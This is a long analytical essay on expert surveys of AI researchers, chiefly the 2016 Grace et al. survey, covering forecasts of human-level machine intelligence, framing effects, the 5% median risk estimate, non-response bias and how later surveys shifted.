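Musk's claim that people should be concerned gets some support from the 5%, and from the 70% of respondents who thought Stuart Russell had described at least a moderately important problem. The survey doesn't support his stronger claims. Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents to compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics, so the answers can't show that AI was the greatest risk to civilisation. They also didn't ask whether a regulator should be able to make companies pause. The closest the questionnaire came was listing "policy research" among its examples of AI safety research, and respondents could want more of that research without supporting Musk's policy.

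The dated forecasts that GeekWire reported from Musk's session on AI and cars can be compared more directly with the survey. Musk expected almost all new cars to be autonomous within ten years, and cars to have no steering wheel within twenty. Respondents' median answer gave truck driving an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Musk was again well ahead of the experts, because he was predicting what factories would be making by then, and with much more confidence.

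Zuckerberg's optimism about the near future fits the survey better. He said AI would bring many improvements to people's lives in the next five to ten years. In the aggregate forecasts, 20 of the 32 narrow tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, including telephone banking, transcribing speech in a noisy room and translating as well as an amateur. Even in the fixed-years framing, which produced later dates, the median answer was at least 50% for 16 of them.

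Those forecasts differ from what Zuckerberg said in two ways. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to, whether or not it had improved anyone's life. The tasks also include little of what he talked about. None is medical diagnosis, and the forecast for surgeon, the only medical occupation in the survey, didn't reach a 50% chance of automation until 2053. The closest task to his safer cars is truck driving.

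Respondents also leaned toward Zuckerberg's view of AI's long-run effects, but his charge of irresponsibility is much harder to reconcile with their answers. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, so if it was irresponsible to raise the possibility of disaster at all, the charge applied to a large part of the field that Facebook was hiring from.

Zuckerberg's statement that he couldn't understand the worry is hard to defend, because the typical machine learning researcher apparently could understand it. He could reasonably defend his attack on Musk's style by replying that he wasn't talking about such researchers. He objected to "doomsday scenarios" and to slowing AI down, and a researcher could favour more safety research, put 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and still dislike Musk's line about robots killing people in the street. Zuckerberg's own remark about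 being careful what one builds is compatible with more safety research.

His argument about cars and hospitals also misses most of what Musk was afraid of. As ITPro observed, Musk was talking about general AI and not about the kind in personal assistants. The survey keeps the two apart, and the 5% belongs only to HLMI. Somebody could want driverless cars as soon as possible and be frightened of HLMI, without any contradiction. Musk, who sold cars and wanted them to drive themselves, was such a person. (His proposed pause might still have delayed the cars, depending on what the regulator covered, so Zuckerberg had a point about the remedy.)

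### The "general consensus"

One report of the quarrel did include expert forecasts. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, a Business Insider article that the World Economic Forum republished, Shead described a "general consensus among AI leaders" that computers were several decades from coming close to human intelligence. He added that some of these leaders doubted computers would ever come close, and that many experts believed computers would "quickly" become superintelligent once they were as smart as people.

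Shead named no survey and gave no distinctive number, so his remark isn't a citation. He may have had this survey in mind, since Business Insider had covered it. He could equally have been thinking of an older poll, such as Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or of what people in the field had been telling reporters for years. "Consensus" would also be an odd word for the 2016 results, since forecasts from the two countries with the most respondents were 48 years apart.

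His claim about superintelligence can be tested against the survey's median estimates, which gave vastly superhuman machines a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. The typical respondent thought a jump within two years unlikely even though the question counted machines that were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, which should have raised the estimates.

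Shead had some justification for writing "many" rather than "most", because 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably correct. That is a lot of people, even if not all of them expected a sudden jump.

The older poll wouldn't have supported the word "quickly" either. Müller and Bostrom reported that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. Thirty years is fast historically, but a reader of a news story about Musk and Zuckerberg would probably not have guessed that "quickly" might mean decades.

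## Whether "decades away" was a fair summary and what follows from it

Skeptics saw little reason to worry yet about human-level AI if it was "decades away", and the survey's 45-year forecast seemed to support them. But Grace's team asked about human-level AI in four ways and got four quite different answers. Even if "decades" was right, skeptics still needed to argue that a distant date was a reason not to worry yet.

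### Four ways of asking

Respondents gave either a number of years or a probability. Some forecast HLMI directly, while others forecast the automation of a few particular occupations and then of all occupations. The table gives the medians from Grace's June post.

| Subject of the question | What respondents named | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Number of years | 10% chance in 15 years, 50% in 40, 90% in 100 |
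| HLMI | Probability | 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20, 30% within 40 |
| All occupations | Number of years | 10% chance in 50 years, 50% in 90, 90% in 200 |
| All occupations | Probability | 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20, 3% within 50 |

Respondents asked to name a number of years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2056, while those asked to name a probability gave it only a 30% chance by the same date. The second group wasn't asked when the chance would reach 50%, but we can extrapolate from their answers. Between year 20 and year 40, the chance that HLMI has not arrived falls from 90% to 70%, which is a decline of about 1.25% of its current value each year. At that rate it would reach 50% in about year 67, or 2083. This is only an illustration, since the medians don't describe any one person and progress could speed up, but it suggests that the choice between two logically equivalent questions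 moved the date by more than 25 years.

Other people show the same pattern. Grace reported that her team had mostly seen it in earlier tests on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The size of the effect depended on the subject. For truck driving, both groups gave machines an even chance within ten years. For the job of AI researcher, AI Impacts lists a median chance within 50 years of 50% in one version and 10% in the other. Perhaps respondents had a fairly definite idea of the progress of self-driving trucks but had to make up an answer about AI researchers.

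Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference, a factor of a thousand at the twenty-year mark. The four versions of the question produced probabilities of 50% and 30% for HLMI by 2056, and 10% and 3% for all occupations by 2066.

### Why jobs should not take longer than tasks

A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation can be automated, including surgery, shop work and AI research. All occupations could become automatable before then, because some tasks may not be part of anybody's job. The probability of full automation of labor by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. Respondents gave much lower probabilities for full automation, and their aggregate date for it was 77 years later than their date for HLMI.

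Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same reversal in later surveys. They wrote that they didn't know what caused it but suggested several possible explanations. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may mistakenly forecast when employers will adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents forecasting the automation of all occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters.

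Disasters can't explain much of the gap in 2016. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years if science isn't disrupted. The chance they give full automation by then should be at least 10% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For that product to be as low as 0.01%, they would have to be 99.9% sure of a major disruption within 20 years, which hardly anyone can have believed.

The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and their median forecast for a 50% chance of automating it was 100 years. Someone who has just placed the hardest job they can think of a century away is unlikely to say that every job could be automated in 40 years. The answers were still slightly inconsistent, because the median for all occupations was 90 years, ten years sooner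 than for the occupation that was supposed to be among the last.

This could support either date. Thinking through particular jobs may have reminded respondents of obstacles they overlooked when they read "every task", which would make the later date the more considered one. Or being asked to name a very hard job may have anchored them to a large number. The survey doesn't show which happened, and anyone who quoted only one date in 2017 was choosing between these explanations, probably without knowing it.

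Averaging doesn't remove the problem. The 45-year figure combines answers from people who named years and people who named probabilities, but it leaves out everyone who was asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues gave that group a separate headline figure of 122 years. If they had treated both as forecasts of the same event and pooled the curves, the combined date would have been between 45 and 122 years away, and the headlines about 2060 would have given a later year.

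### How far apart respondents were

Respondents also disagreed when they answered the same question. In the aggregate forecasts, those who had studied in Asia put an even chance of HLMI 30 years away, and those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't explain the gap, and the two groups' forecasts for particular jobs make it harder to explain. They differed by less than five months on truck driving, but by about ten years on retail sales (10 years for Asia, 20 for North America) and surgery (31 and 41). The Asian group didn't always give the earliest date. For AI research, respondents who had studied in Europe gave 80 years, compared with 109 for the Asian group and 124 for the North American one.

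The wording of the question also affected the forecasts more than region did. The Asian group expected machines to do every task better than people in 30 years, but to be able to do the job of an AI researcher only in 109 years. Asking about all occupations instead of HLMI made the forecast 74 years later for Asia and 95 years later for North America, both more than the 44-year gap between the regions.

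Individual respondents were unsure too. The typical respondent who named years spread the middle 80% of their probability over 85 years, from 2031 to 2116. Many respondents probably had no firm opinion about when HLMI would arrive. A reader who knew only that experts disagreed might have missed this and pictured two confident camps, one expecting HLMI soon and the other late.

### What each side could claim

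"Decades away" is still a fairly good summary of the survey. For the sample as a whole, every published even-chance date for HLMI or for the automation of all jobs, whether an aggregate or a median, was at least 40 years off. Even the aggregate for respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI three decades away. The phrase is easier to defend than "2060" because it is vaguer. Skeptics could accurately say that machine learning researchers as a group thought HLMI was probably several decades off.

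The summary has to keep the word "probably", however, because the typical respondent who named years gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, and the aggregate forecast reached 10% in nine. Risk proponents could fairly say that researchers hadn't ruled out early arrival, but not that the typical researcher expected it, since the median probability for the next ten years was only 1%.

Both sides could also say that there was no consensus on a date. This suits proponents slightly better because the uncertainty makes very early arrival harder to exclude, though it also makes very late arrival harder to exclude. Respondents who named years for all occupations left a 10% chance that full automation would take more than two centuries.

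### Distance and danger

Nobody can infer how dangerous HLMI will be from a forecast of when it will arrive. Respondents' median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome isn't tied to any date, so it applies whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or 2130. A later arrival reduces the danger only if people use the time well or the world becomes safer for some other reason.

Many of those who worried had never claimed that HLMI was close. Müller and Bostrom introduced their earlier survey by describing a concern that such machines would arrive "in a few decades" and bring significant risks. Anyone who answered that concern in 2017 by saying AI was decades away was agreeing with its premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still mentions that people commonly dismiss such scenarios as too improbable or too far off to deserve concern.

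HLMI may also be the wrong event to forecast. A machine could be dangerous long before it can do every task, including folding laundry, better and more cheaply than people. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong made this objection to the 2023 survey in *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)*, arguing that AI could kill everyone without reaching either milestone and that progress towards them is a poor guide to how close such an AI is. If that's right, the HLMI date is at best an upper limit on how long people have to prepare. The objection also weakens the case of any proponent who cites the 10% chance of early HLMI as a measure of near-term danger.

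### Starting early or waiting

The usual answer to "it's decades away" is that preparation may take decades too. Suppose that learning to make HLMI safe takes 20 years of work. Work begun in 2016 would finish in 2036, and the answers of survey respondents who named probabilities imply a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive first. Work begun in 2036 would finish in 2056, and that chance would rise to 30%, or to 50% based on the answers of respondents who named years.

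Waiting would thus have added at least 20 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. If finished preparation would have removed the whole of the median 5% risk, the cost of waiting was

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or a 1% chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity. That seems a great deal to pay for putting off some research. The sum rests on invented assumptions about how long the work takes and how well it succeeds, and it multiplies medians from different questions, so only its rough size means anything.

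The same calculation gives a very different result with the occupations answers. The chance of being too late rises from 0.01% to less than 3%, and the risk added by waiting falls to less than 0.15%. Because of this framing effect, someone who trusts the HLMI answers has a much stronger reason to start early than someone who trusts the occupations answers, although both sets of answers came from the same field in the same two months.

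The best argument against an early start is that the work may be wasted. Nobody in 2017 could be sure which methods would produce HLMI, and safety techniques designed for one kind of system might be useless for another. Later researchers would have better tools and more capable machines to experiment on. Peter McCluskey thought many AI researchers believed roughly this. Meanwhile, the money and talent could go to problems that were already hurting people. If work done 40 years ahead has only a one-in-five chance of still being relevant, a year of it is worth about ten weeks of work on the right system.

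That is a good reason to choose early work carefully but a weaker reason to do none, because some of it doesn't depend on the design of the eventual machine. Stuart Russell, for instance, doesn't mention neural networks in his argument about badly specified goals. It also takes time to train people for the later work, whatever that work turns out to be.

Research is also hard to compress, and here the survey has some indirect evidence. Grace's team asked how much less progress AI would have made in the previous decade with half the researcher effort, and the median answer of 71 people was 30% less. If progress grows as some power *a* of effort, then

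0.5^a = 0.7

which makes *a* about 0.51, close to a square root. To do the same work in half the time, a field would have to double its rate of progress, which would take almost four times as many researchers and nearly twice as many researcher-years in total. These answers were about making AI more capable, and safety research may behave differently. If it behaves similarly, though, a small group starting early gets more done for the same effort than a large group starting late, and that offsets part of the waste.

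How much early work was worth doing in 2017 therefore depended on how long preparation would take and how much of that work would still be useful later. The dates respondents gave weren't enough to determine either.

### How the milestones turned out

The forecasts for narrow tasks came due much sooner than those for HLMI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared the median date for a 50% chance of each of the 32 milestones with what AI had achieved by 2023. He admitted that it's hard and subjective to say exactly when AI first managed something. Overall, he judged the forecasts "just right", with six milestones predicted too early and six too late.

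The dates in his table are a bit less even than that. Six milestones were reached early, two on time (high-school essays and poker) and three up to a year late. Another six, including folding laundry and beating people at Angry Birds, had not been reached although their dates had arrived or passed. Fifteen were not yet due.

Respondents had predicted 2026 for all six of the milestones that arrived early. So they were too optimistic about much of what they expected within seven years, and too cautious about several things they expected in ten. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

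Alexander used the answers of respondents who named a number of years. Respondents who named probabilities often gave answers that implied later dates. For example, they gave phone banking only a 40% chance by 2026, whereas those who named years expected it by 2022. Judged by the 40% figure, phone banking wasn't late in 2023. The Angry Birds forecast was harder to excuse, because the median respondent who named years was 90% sure of success by 2022.

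The record is still evidence that AI researchers can forecast some things. But the forecasts that could be scored were for well-defined tasks a few years away, and success with those is only modest evidence that a 45-year forecast for machines that can do everything is accurate.

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the new respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of the 32 milestones came earlier than they predicted and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the respondents predicted the poker milestone for 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

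Alexander suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates for the milestones moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if respondents had repeated their old numbers, and not at all if respondents had kept their old dates. On this theory, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the numbers that sounded right happened to be right that year, and "45 years" might have meant little more than "very hard but possible".

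### How the HLMI date moved

The later surveys partly test that theory, because if respondents habitually answered "45 years", the 2022 survey would have produced a date of 2067.

| When respondents answered | Number of respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
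| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI was 2060, a year earlier than the 2016 survey's (AI Impacts first reported 2059 and later corrected its calculations), so respondents apparently hadn't just repeated the old number of years. But the forecast for all jobs moved 26 years later. The table leaves out the 2019 survey by other researchers because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many of the questions.

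The large change came in 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. The organisers had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away, so respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about the particular things it might do.

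The date by which the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI hardly changed, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. The date for a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier. Most of the change since 2017 has therefore been in how long respondents think HLMI might take if it doesn't come very soon.

The newest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the forecast dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. Only 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names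 from.

The 2042 and 2061 dates appear to come from the same question. Portfolio gives the same definition of HLMI and says respondents estimated when it would become 50% likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the surveys have used "almost entirely identical questions every year". So the 19-year difference probably reflects changed opinions, although most of the respondents were different too.

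The old contradictions also remain. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. In the newest survey, respondents still expected full automation of labor 56 years after HLMI. People who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years before everyone else in 2023, a smaller gap than the 44 years in 2016, but the 2016 figure compared Asia with North America alone.

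Answers about AI timelines still depend heavily on definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

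Later surveys record what researchers came to believe, which doesn't show that the 2016 forecast was wrong. Its even chance of HLMI by 2061 can't be shown wrong in 2026. It also gave a 10% chance by 2025, and HLMI's absence doesn't make that estimate a mistake, because it implied a 90% chance that HLMI wouldn't arrive by then. Writers who said in 2017 that researchers thought HLMI was probably decades away reported that view correctly, regardless of what happened later. Saying that HLMI *was* decades away was instead a prediction, which can't yet be settled.

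The revisions do count against using the date to schedule preparations. A government that accepted the 45-year estimate in 2017 and planned to start preparing when HLMI was 20 years away would have expected to begin in 2041. By December 2024, the researchers' estimate had fallen to about 18 years, so by their figures the planned starting point had already passed.

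## Whether the survey showed a worried field

Grace and her colleagues asked respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was to turn out terribly, whether Stuart Russell's argument described an important problem, and whether society should give safety research more priority. They never asked whether respondents were worried about AI. People who wrote about the survey inferred worry or calm from the answers, and the results of each question could support either.

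### The question behind the 5%

According to AI Impacts' results page, respondents were told to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". They then rated how positive or negative they expected its overall long-run impact on humanity to be by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Respondents had no earlier HLMIs to count and no agreed model to calculate from, so the 5% median isn't a scientific measurement of the risk of extinction. Someone who answered 5% thought there was a 95% chance of something better, so the median also doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expected a disaster. The probability is easy to mistake for a share of respondents because Grace and colleagues' table also includes two 5% figures that are shares: 5% ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and 5% wanted society to give safety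 research much less priority.

The assumption that HLMI will exist makes little difference in the very long run. The typical respondent who named years thought HLMI 90% likely within a century, so dropping the assumption lowers the 5% only to about 4.5%. It matters much more for the near future. The typical respondent who named probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years. If early HLMI is as dangerous as late HLMI, the chance that it arrives by 2036 *and* turns out extremely badly is

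0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one in 200. This multiplies medians from different questions, so it is only rough. But a newspaper reader who took the 5% as the chance of a catastrophe in the next couple of decades was overstating the typical respondent's fear about tenfold.

### How the individual answers were spread

The median also gives little indication of how far respondents agreed. Two fields of 100 researchers could both have a median of 5% even if everyone in the first answered 5%, while in the second 49 people answered 0%, two answered 5% and 49 answered 50%. The second field would be split between people who see no danger and people who see an even chance of it, and its mean would be almost 25%, compared with 5% in the first.

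Grace's June chart shows all 355 answers as columns, but neither the paper nor AI Impacts' results page gives the mean. Each person's five probabilities add up to 100%, so the five means must too, but the medians add up to only 80%. The means are therefore 20 points higher in total, as happens when some people give an outcome a much higher probability than most do. Some of those 20 points probably belong to the extremely bad outcome, but the published figures don't show how many.

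AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used a similar question, gives a better idea of the spread of opinion. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The 2016 answers may have had a similar distribution, with many near zero and a long tail of high estimates, although the question was different.

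### "Only 5%" or "one in twenty"

Many newspapers called the 5% low, while Grace wrote "one in twenty". Both are accurate. A rough calculation shows what a 5% chance could cost. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. If an extremely bad outcome means that everyone dies, a 5% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of

0.05 × 7.5 billion = 375 million lives

which is more than the population of the United States. Now suppose that a $10 billion research programme could lower the chance from 5% to 4.9%. It would save 7.5 million lives on average, at about $1,300 each, without counting anybody not yet born. Extinction was only the survey's example, so this overstates the loss. But if just a fifth of the 5% stands for extinction, and the programme still removes a fiftieth of the risk, the price is about $6,700 a life, which is still cheap.

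A skeptic could reply that the median probabilities for the two good outcomes were 20% and 25%, and that machines able to do all medical research would save lives too. That is a good reason to want HLMI but a weaker reason to ignore the bad outcomes, since research can make those less likely without making the good ones less likely. The reply is stronger against measures that would delay HLMI, because they would also delay its benefits.

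Some people who work on AI find numbers of this size shocking. In an interview reported by the Czech technology site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called his own figure absurdly high.

### Whether respondents meant 5%

The expected-loss argument assumes that people who answered 5% meant it. Grace allowed in 2017 that they might not have, and AI Impacts later gave 0.01% and 0.000001% as examples of what they might really mean. This would change the sums enormously:

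| Actual chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Cost per life saved by the $10 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 375 million | $1,300 |
| 0.01% | 750,000 | $670,000 |
| 0.000001% | 75 | $6.7 billion |

At the bottom of the table, the money would be better spent on almost anything else.

The question's format may have affected the answers, but it probably isn't the main cause of the 5% median. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which encourages round numbers, and all five medians are multiples of five. Someone with no opinion might also have started from 20% for each outcome and adjusted from there, leaving too much on the extremes. But the 2023 question didn't ask respondents to divide 100% among outcomes, and its median was also 5%.

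Machine learning researchers also seem willing to give very small numbers when they mean them. In 2016, among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of full automation of labor within 20 years was 0.01%. People who thought an extremely bad outcome was practically impossible could have answered 0% or 1%, although few had probably thought carefully about the difference between 1% and 5%.

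The objection applies only to people who gave small numbers. A respondent who answers 25% may be badly wrong but is unlikely to have meant 0.01%. The popular science site IFLScience quotes the 2023 paper as reporting that 38% of respondents, asked the same question as in 2016, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. (The site also calls the 5% median a mean, which would make the spread of opinion look much narrower than it was.) The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the median in a cost-benefit calculation, but it can't account for all of the concern.

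### How the same table served both sides

Grace and colleagues put the answers about risk and safety in a single supplementary table. Risk proponents and skeptics could both quote the table correctly while citing entirely different numbers from it.

| Question | What a risk proponent could quote | What a skeptic could quote |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run impact | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome | Medians of 20% and 25% for the two good outcomes |
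| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | 70% say at least moderately important | 5% say among the most important in the field |
| Value of working on it now | 36% say at least as valuable as other problems | 63% say less valuable |
| Difficulty of the problem | 75% say at least as hard as other problems | 26% say easier |
| Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? | 29% say likely | 50% say unlikely |
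| Priority for AI safety research | 47% want more | 52% want the same or less |

The second and third rows are compatible. Since 70% of respondents thought Russell's problem at least moderately important and 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems in AI, at least 33% must have thought both. (The two questions came as a set, so roughly the same people should have answered them.) "Worried" seems too strong a word for this group, but it would be wrong to call them dismissive.

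The 70% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, partly because of the answer options. The questions about value, difficulty and priority each had a neutral middle option, such as "about the same". The middle option for importance was "Yes, a moderately important problem", so the 31% who chose it counted as agreeing. Respondents had also just read a persuasive statement of Russell's argument, with no counterargument. The 39% who chose one of the two stronger answers are better evidence of agreement. The paper's table also slightly understates one of those answers, giving the fourth option as "an important problem" where AI Impacts lists "a very important problem". Slate Star Codex repeated the weaker wording.

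The 63% is also hard to interpret. Respondents compared the value of working on the problem "today" with that of "other problems in AI", so some may have thought it important but premature to work on. Grace's team also didn't ask a control question. If they had asked the same people about machine translation, for example, most of those who worked on something else might also have rated it below other problems. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether 36% is low or remarkably high for a topic that few respondents worked on.

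The 47% who wanted more safety research and the 63% who thought work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work add up to 110%, so if the respondents to the two questions were alike, at least a tenth of them held both views. The two views can be consistent, because safety research covered much more than Russell's problem. Someone can also rank a topic below average and still think it deserves more than it gets, especially when it gets very little.

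### The authors' own wording

Grace and colleagues headed their finding about priorities "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI". This reads as a recommendation, while the headings of the other three key findings present the results as researchers' views. The 48% of respondents who wanted this research prioritized more than it is now weren't a majority. Grace and colleagues relied on medians elsewhere in the same list, and the median answer to this question was "about the same as it is now", since 52% chose that or something lower.

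They could point out in their defence that respondents who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by four to one. A heading such as "Far more researchers want more safety research than less" would have conveyed this accurately.

In her June post, Grace claimed "broad support" and also wrote that the survey confirmed a perception that AI risk "has moved to being a mainstream concern" among researchers. A single survey can show how common a concern is, but showing that it had grown would have required an earlier survey with the same questions and a similar sample, and none existed.

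The claim that the 2016 survey showed a worried field was an overstatement, and a similar one appeared years later. Writing in TIME about the 2023 survey, Pillay (2024) said that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Researchers did not all agree on this in 2016 or in December 2024, when more than a quarter of respondents did not call for more safety research.

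However, not all of the authors' choices favoured alarm. They left the 5% out of the abstract, where reporters were most likely to see it. They headed the result about outcomes with the finding that researchers thought HLMI was likely to go well. They also reported the median, which was probably lower than the mean. A team that wanted to frighten people could have chosen differently in each case without reporting false numbers.

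### Who replied

If the four fifths of researchers who didn't respond were much less worried than those who did, the 2016 survey would make the field look more worried than it was. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the 2023 survey, suspecting that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened it and would have answered differently if they had.

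Even the worst case leaves something standing. With 355 answers and a median of 5%, at least 178 people gave an extremely bad outcome 5% or more. If every single non-respondent would have given less, those 178 would still make up 11% of the 1,634 researchers contacted. Suppose, less drastically, that half of respondents gave 5% or more and that non-respondents were half as likely to. Then the share across everyone contacted would be

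0.21 × 0.50 + 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.30

In that case the median for the whole field would be below 5%, but nearly a third of researchers would still put the risk at 5% or more. Non-response could therefore make claims about "the median researcher" wrong, though even then the concern would not be confined to a few eccentrics.

The invitation was vague, so people who disliked questions about extinction mostly had to leave partway to avoid them, and any large bias would probably have come from those departures. A quarter of those who started never reached the question about outcomes. The questions about an intelligence explosion came shortly before it and may have put off some people who thought the subject silly. But even if everyone who left would have answered 0%, more than a third of the people who started would still have given 5% or more.

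Grace and colleagues didn't publish a test of whether citations or seniority predicted answers about risk, so the comparison with non-respondents helps less with those answers than with the forecast dates. Highly cited researchers were underrepresented, and they may have been calmer or more worried than the rest.

The 2023 survey provides the best check on whether concern about AI risk led people to respond. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. People who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher estimates of risk,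 which lowered the survey's overall risk estimates. Women were also less likely to respond but expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the two gaps partly offset each other.

These checks come from the people who ran the survey and concern a later round with a different sample, but they do make it hard to believe that worried volunteers alone produced the 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. They differed from the researchers in other ways too, and they answered more than two years later, but strong self-selection would probably have produced numbers closer to theirs.

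### Whether concerned authors shaped the result

The authors' and funders' ties to the AI risk movement could have affected who replied, how the team worded the questions, or which results it emphasised.

Recipients may have recognised the authors or their institutions in the invitation. AI Impacts says that response rates in its surveys were similar across different logos and affiliations. It also notes that presumably fewer people knew the authors in 2016, yet that year's survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one and the same median probability for an extremely bad outcome.

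The question about outcomes seems fair. It offers two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, with an example for each extreme. Respondents also answered it well before they read Russell's argument, so his argument can't have produced the 5%. But they had already answered questions about an intelligence explosion, which could have made them think of dramatic outcomes, both good and bad. The questions about Russell's argument are easier to criticise, for the reasons given above.

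AI Impacts responds to concerns about its funders by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. The first point is less reassuring than intended, since money may be easy to find because funders expect to like the results. But the questionnaire can be judged without guessing at motives. The questions about Russell's argument are somewhat slanted, while the one that produced the 5% has very little slant.

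### What later surveys add

AI Impacts reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every survey it has run, including the one in 2022, whatever the wording. The table gives the known figures on the spread of estimates. The 2023 figure for the next 100 years comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

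| Year of answers | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | Not published |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

The repeated 5% shows that the 2016 result wasn't a fluke of one sample, but the actual risk may not be 5%, since researchers can keep making the same mistake.

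The median doubled in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more of them choose the higher number. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave more than 10%. In 2024, with all three wordings combined, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

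Opinion on safety research has changed more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted more of it rose from 47% in 2016 to 72% by December 2024. Scott Alexander had guessed in 2017 that the next survey might "break the 50% mark". Anyone who claimed in 2017 that a majority wanted more safety research was wrong, though the newer survey would support that claim.

Researchers who take the risk seriously may still worry more about other things. In the 2024 answers, 83% said that AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is apparently the study by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. The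 3% is compatible with the 5% or 10% medians, because a researcher can see a one-in-ten chance of eventual catastrophe and still worry more about what AI is doing now.

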